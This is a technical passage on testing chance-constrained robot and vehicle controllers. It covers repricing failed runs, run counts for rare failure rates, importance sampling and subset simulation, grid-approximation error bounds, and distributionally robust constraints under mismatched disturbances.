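The losses therefore account for the whole difference between the highest achievable safety and the controller's own. In the go-or-stay example, that difference is $0.9-0.6=0.3$, and it comes from one decision that loses 0.9 in a third of all runs. A robot that always takes the shortcut loses 0.2 in every run. Decisions that lose nearly all of the remaining chance of success suggest that the controller is giving up, while many small losses suggest that it is taking a risky route.

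If the violation is reversible, the tester should also check whether the controller returns to the safe set afterwards. A controller that doesn't return needs a limit on the duration or depth of violations, even if its success rate is exactly as specified.

### Reprice the failed runs

The obvious test is to add a penalty for each failure and solve again. A penalty below the multiplier $\lambda$ will not reveal that the controller fails on purpose, because it adds the same amount to the objective for every policy that just meets the requirement. In the go-or-stay example, $\lambda$ is 22.2, and with penalties of 5, 10 and 20 the robot still stays at the start in a third of its runs. A tester who stopped at 20 might wrongly conclude that the failures have nothing to do with saving battery.

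The charge therefore has to exceed $\lambda$, which the solver outputs. Even then, such a charge can't distinguish between two policies that fail equally often but at different costs. A more revealing experiment gives every failed run the same total cost, at least as high as that of the highest-cost successful run, so that failing never has a lower cost than succeeding.

In the counterexample by Roche and colleagues, the gamble costs 25 when it succeeds and 15 when it fails, including the penalty, while the safe route costs 20. At a required success rate of 70%, the planner gambles in half of all runs. If every failure costs 25 instead, the gamble averages 25, so the planner always takes the safe route and its success rate rises to 100%. A jump like this is a bad test result, because it shows that the planner was gambling only because failures had a low cost.

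For the robot with two routes and a 60% requirement, fixing the total cost of a failed run at 20 makes it take the shortcut in every run. It no longer stays at the start, but 30% of its runs still fail. These failures result from taking the lower-cost route, and the operator can decide whether to accept them. The experiment cannot be used to test a controller that minimises the conditional cost or the counted-run objective, since neither objective includes the cost of failed runs.

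### How many runs are enough

If 60% of 1,000 runs succeed, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{1000}}\approx0.015,$$

so the true rate probably lies between 57% and 63%. The standard policy in the slit layout succeeded in 56% of its runs, about 2.3 standard errors below the requirement. Chance alone would produce a result that low about once in 90 tests. That is weak evidence of a real shortfall, given that the experiment tested eight such policies.

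Testing a stricter limit on the failure probability takes far more runs. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean runs. Showing that a controller fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Allowing one failure raises this to about 47,000 runs, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000. The tester has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely.

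A controller that is only slightly better than required will usually fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Measuring a small failure rate accurately takes even more runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives the relative variance of the plain estimate as $(1-p)/(pN)$ for $N$ runs. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about a million runs.

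*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planning software. The tests simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck, with random errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. By the rule above, this shows only that it collides in fewer than about one run in 670. At that rate of testing, 30,000 runs would take more than 16 days.

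They then trained two programs to look for position errors that cause a collision. One uses reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for more probable errors. The other repeatedly generates sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30% and learns to produce more like them. After training, the first caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the second in 3.1%. The second program's collisions were more varied and involved more probable errors.

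Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, because both programs choose the errors deliberately. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the general point that a counterexample proves failure is possible but doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable. The individual collisions are still useful for diagnosis. Of the nine that the second program found, Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. They attributed the other five to the planner.

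Subset simulation estimates the failure rate. It splits a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes. For example, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be split into four stages, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the relative standard error would be about 19%. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 runs to match that. In practice, the samples are correlated, so the gain is smaller. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already use such techniques to test driving systems, but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

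Searches like these can overlook deliberate failures if they measure danger by the distance to an obstacle, because a robot that gives up and never leaves the start is never close to hitting anything. The tester should therefore check the robot's actions for signs of giving up, and use rare-event methods to look for accidents.

### What the grid bound guarantees

Dynamic programming computes the policy on a grid, but the robot moves continuously. Schmid and colleagues prove that a policy with safety $\alpha$ on the grid has a safety of at least

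$$\alpha-N\,h_x\,M_x\,\bar\mu\,\Delta_x$$

in the continuous model. $M_x$ is the number of cells and $\bar\mu$ the area of the largest one, so on a regular grid their product is roughly the area of the safe set. $\Delta_x$ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell. The constant $h_x$ limits how quickly the probability density of the next position can change when the present position shifts.

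The inputs for the delivery robot are easy to find. There are 15 steps, the floor has an area of 100, and the cells are 0.2 units wide, so $\Delta_x$ is 0.283. The random push has a variance of $\sigma^2=0.025$ in each direction. If the robot stands still, the density of its next position is steepest one standard deviation from the centre, which gives

$$h_x=\frac{e^{-1/2}}{2\pi\sigma^3}\approx24.4.$$

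The error term is then

$$15\times24.4\times100\times0.283\approx10{,}400.$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the theorem guarantees a safety of at least about $-10{,}400$, which is true of any policy. Obstacles make the safe area somewhat smaller than 100, but the bound is still uninformative. A designer could compensate for the error by raising $\alpha$ on the grid if the error were below 0.4. Getting it that low would take cells about 26,000 times narrower, or 1.7 trillion cells for the position alone.

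The bound is loose because the proof applies the steepest slope to the whole floor, although a push rarely moves the robot more than half a unit. A sharper calculation compares the distributions of the robot's next position when it starts from opposite corners of a cell. It limits the error to 0.63 per step, or 9.4 over 15 steps, which is still useless. Getting the 15-step bound below 0.4 would take about 1.8 million position cells instead of 2,500.

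An empty bound doesn't mean that the policy is unsafe. The grid-based policies succeeded in 56% to 62% of simulated runs. Simulating the continuous model is better evidence here, because the results include both the effect of the grid and the error from estimating the transition probabilities from 500 simulated moves per action. The theorem doesn't cover that estimation error.

A designer who needs a proof could build the approximation error into the dynamic programme, as *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* does. That method preserves a lower bound on the probability of success, but it maximises that probability instead of minimising cost.

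### When the real disturbances differ

All the tests so far assume that the simulator draws disturbances from the right distribution. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, point out that an ordinary chance constraint makes the same assumption. They schedule heating, batteries and car charging in a home, using driving habits fitted to a travel survey. Those habits change with the season, the electricity tariff and the household. A *distributionally robust* constraint must therefore hold for every distribution $\nu$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of the assumed one, $\hat\nu$. For the safety of a whole run, it reads

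$$\inf_{\nu:\,d(\nu,\hat\nu)\le\epsilon}P_\nu(\text{safe run})\ge\alpha.$$

Even a small error in the assumed average disturbance can matter. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) simulated a quadrotor flying into the corner between a wall and the floor. The ordinary controller assumed random changes in velocity with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 cm/s per step in each direction. In one test, the real changes had a mean of about 0.5 cm/s towards the wall and floor, and a standard deviation 7% larger than assumed.

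The controllers had to keep the CVaR over the worst 20% of runs within each limit. The table shows the highest share of runs that violated a limit at any one time step.

| Controller | Violations | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% | – |
| Larger assumed variance | 9.2% | 0.7% |
| Margin for errors in mean and variance | 0.45% | 17.4% |
| True mean and variance known | 3.2% | 1.1% |

With the ordinary controller, the worst 20% of runs ended an average of 1.3 cm beyond the wall, which broke the CVaR limit. A chance constraint allowing 20% violations at each step would still have held. It helped to assume a larger variance, but Sun and colleagues conclude that this doesn't replace a margin for a shifted mean. Changing the shape of the distribution while keeping its mean and variance made little difference. A tester with limited time should therefore start by adding a small constant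 push in the most dangerous direction.

The robust margin is much more conservative than one computed from the true mean and variance, because it covers every disturbance within the chosen distance. It is also valid only if disturbances at different steps are independent. A wind gust lasting several steps violates this condition, so the tester should simulate gusts separately.

A robust guarantee can be as uninformative as the grid bound. Yuan and colleagues prove that their constraint holds if the expected total violation stays below its budget by a margin. That margin includes half the range of possible totals divided by the square root of the permitted violation probability. If this probability is 25% or less, the margin is at least the whole range. The condition can then be met only if the budget is at least the worst possible total, and no run could exceed such a budget. In training,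 they instead estimate the spread from observed totals.

A controller's average objective value is a poor indicator that its disturbance model is wrong. Chaudhary and colleagues trained their Mars controller without random disturbances during the flight, then tested it with increasing amounts. At 15 times the nominal level, it still met every requirement. At about 30 times, the spread of arrival positions and velocities became too large, although every flight still reached the region where Mars's gravity dominates. At 60 times, only 61.4% of flights reached that region, yet mean fuel use had fallen by 0.8%, so an operator who watched only the fuel would have seen a slight improvement.
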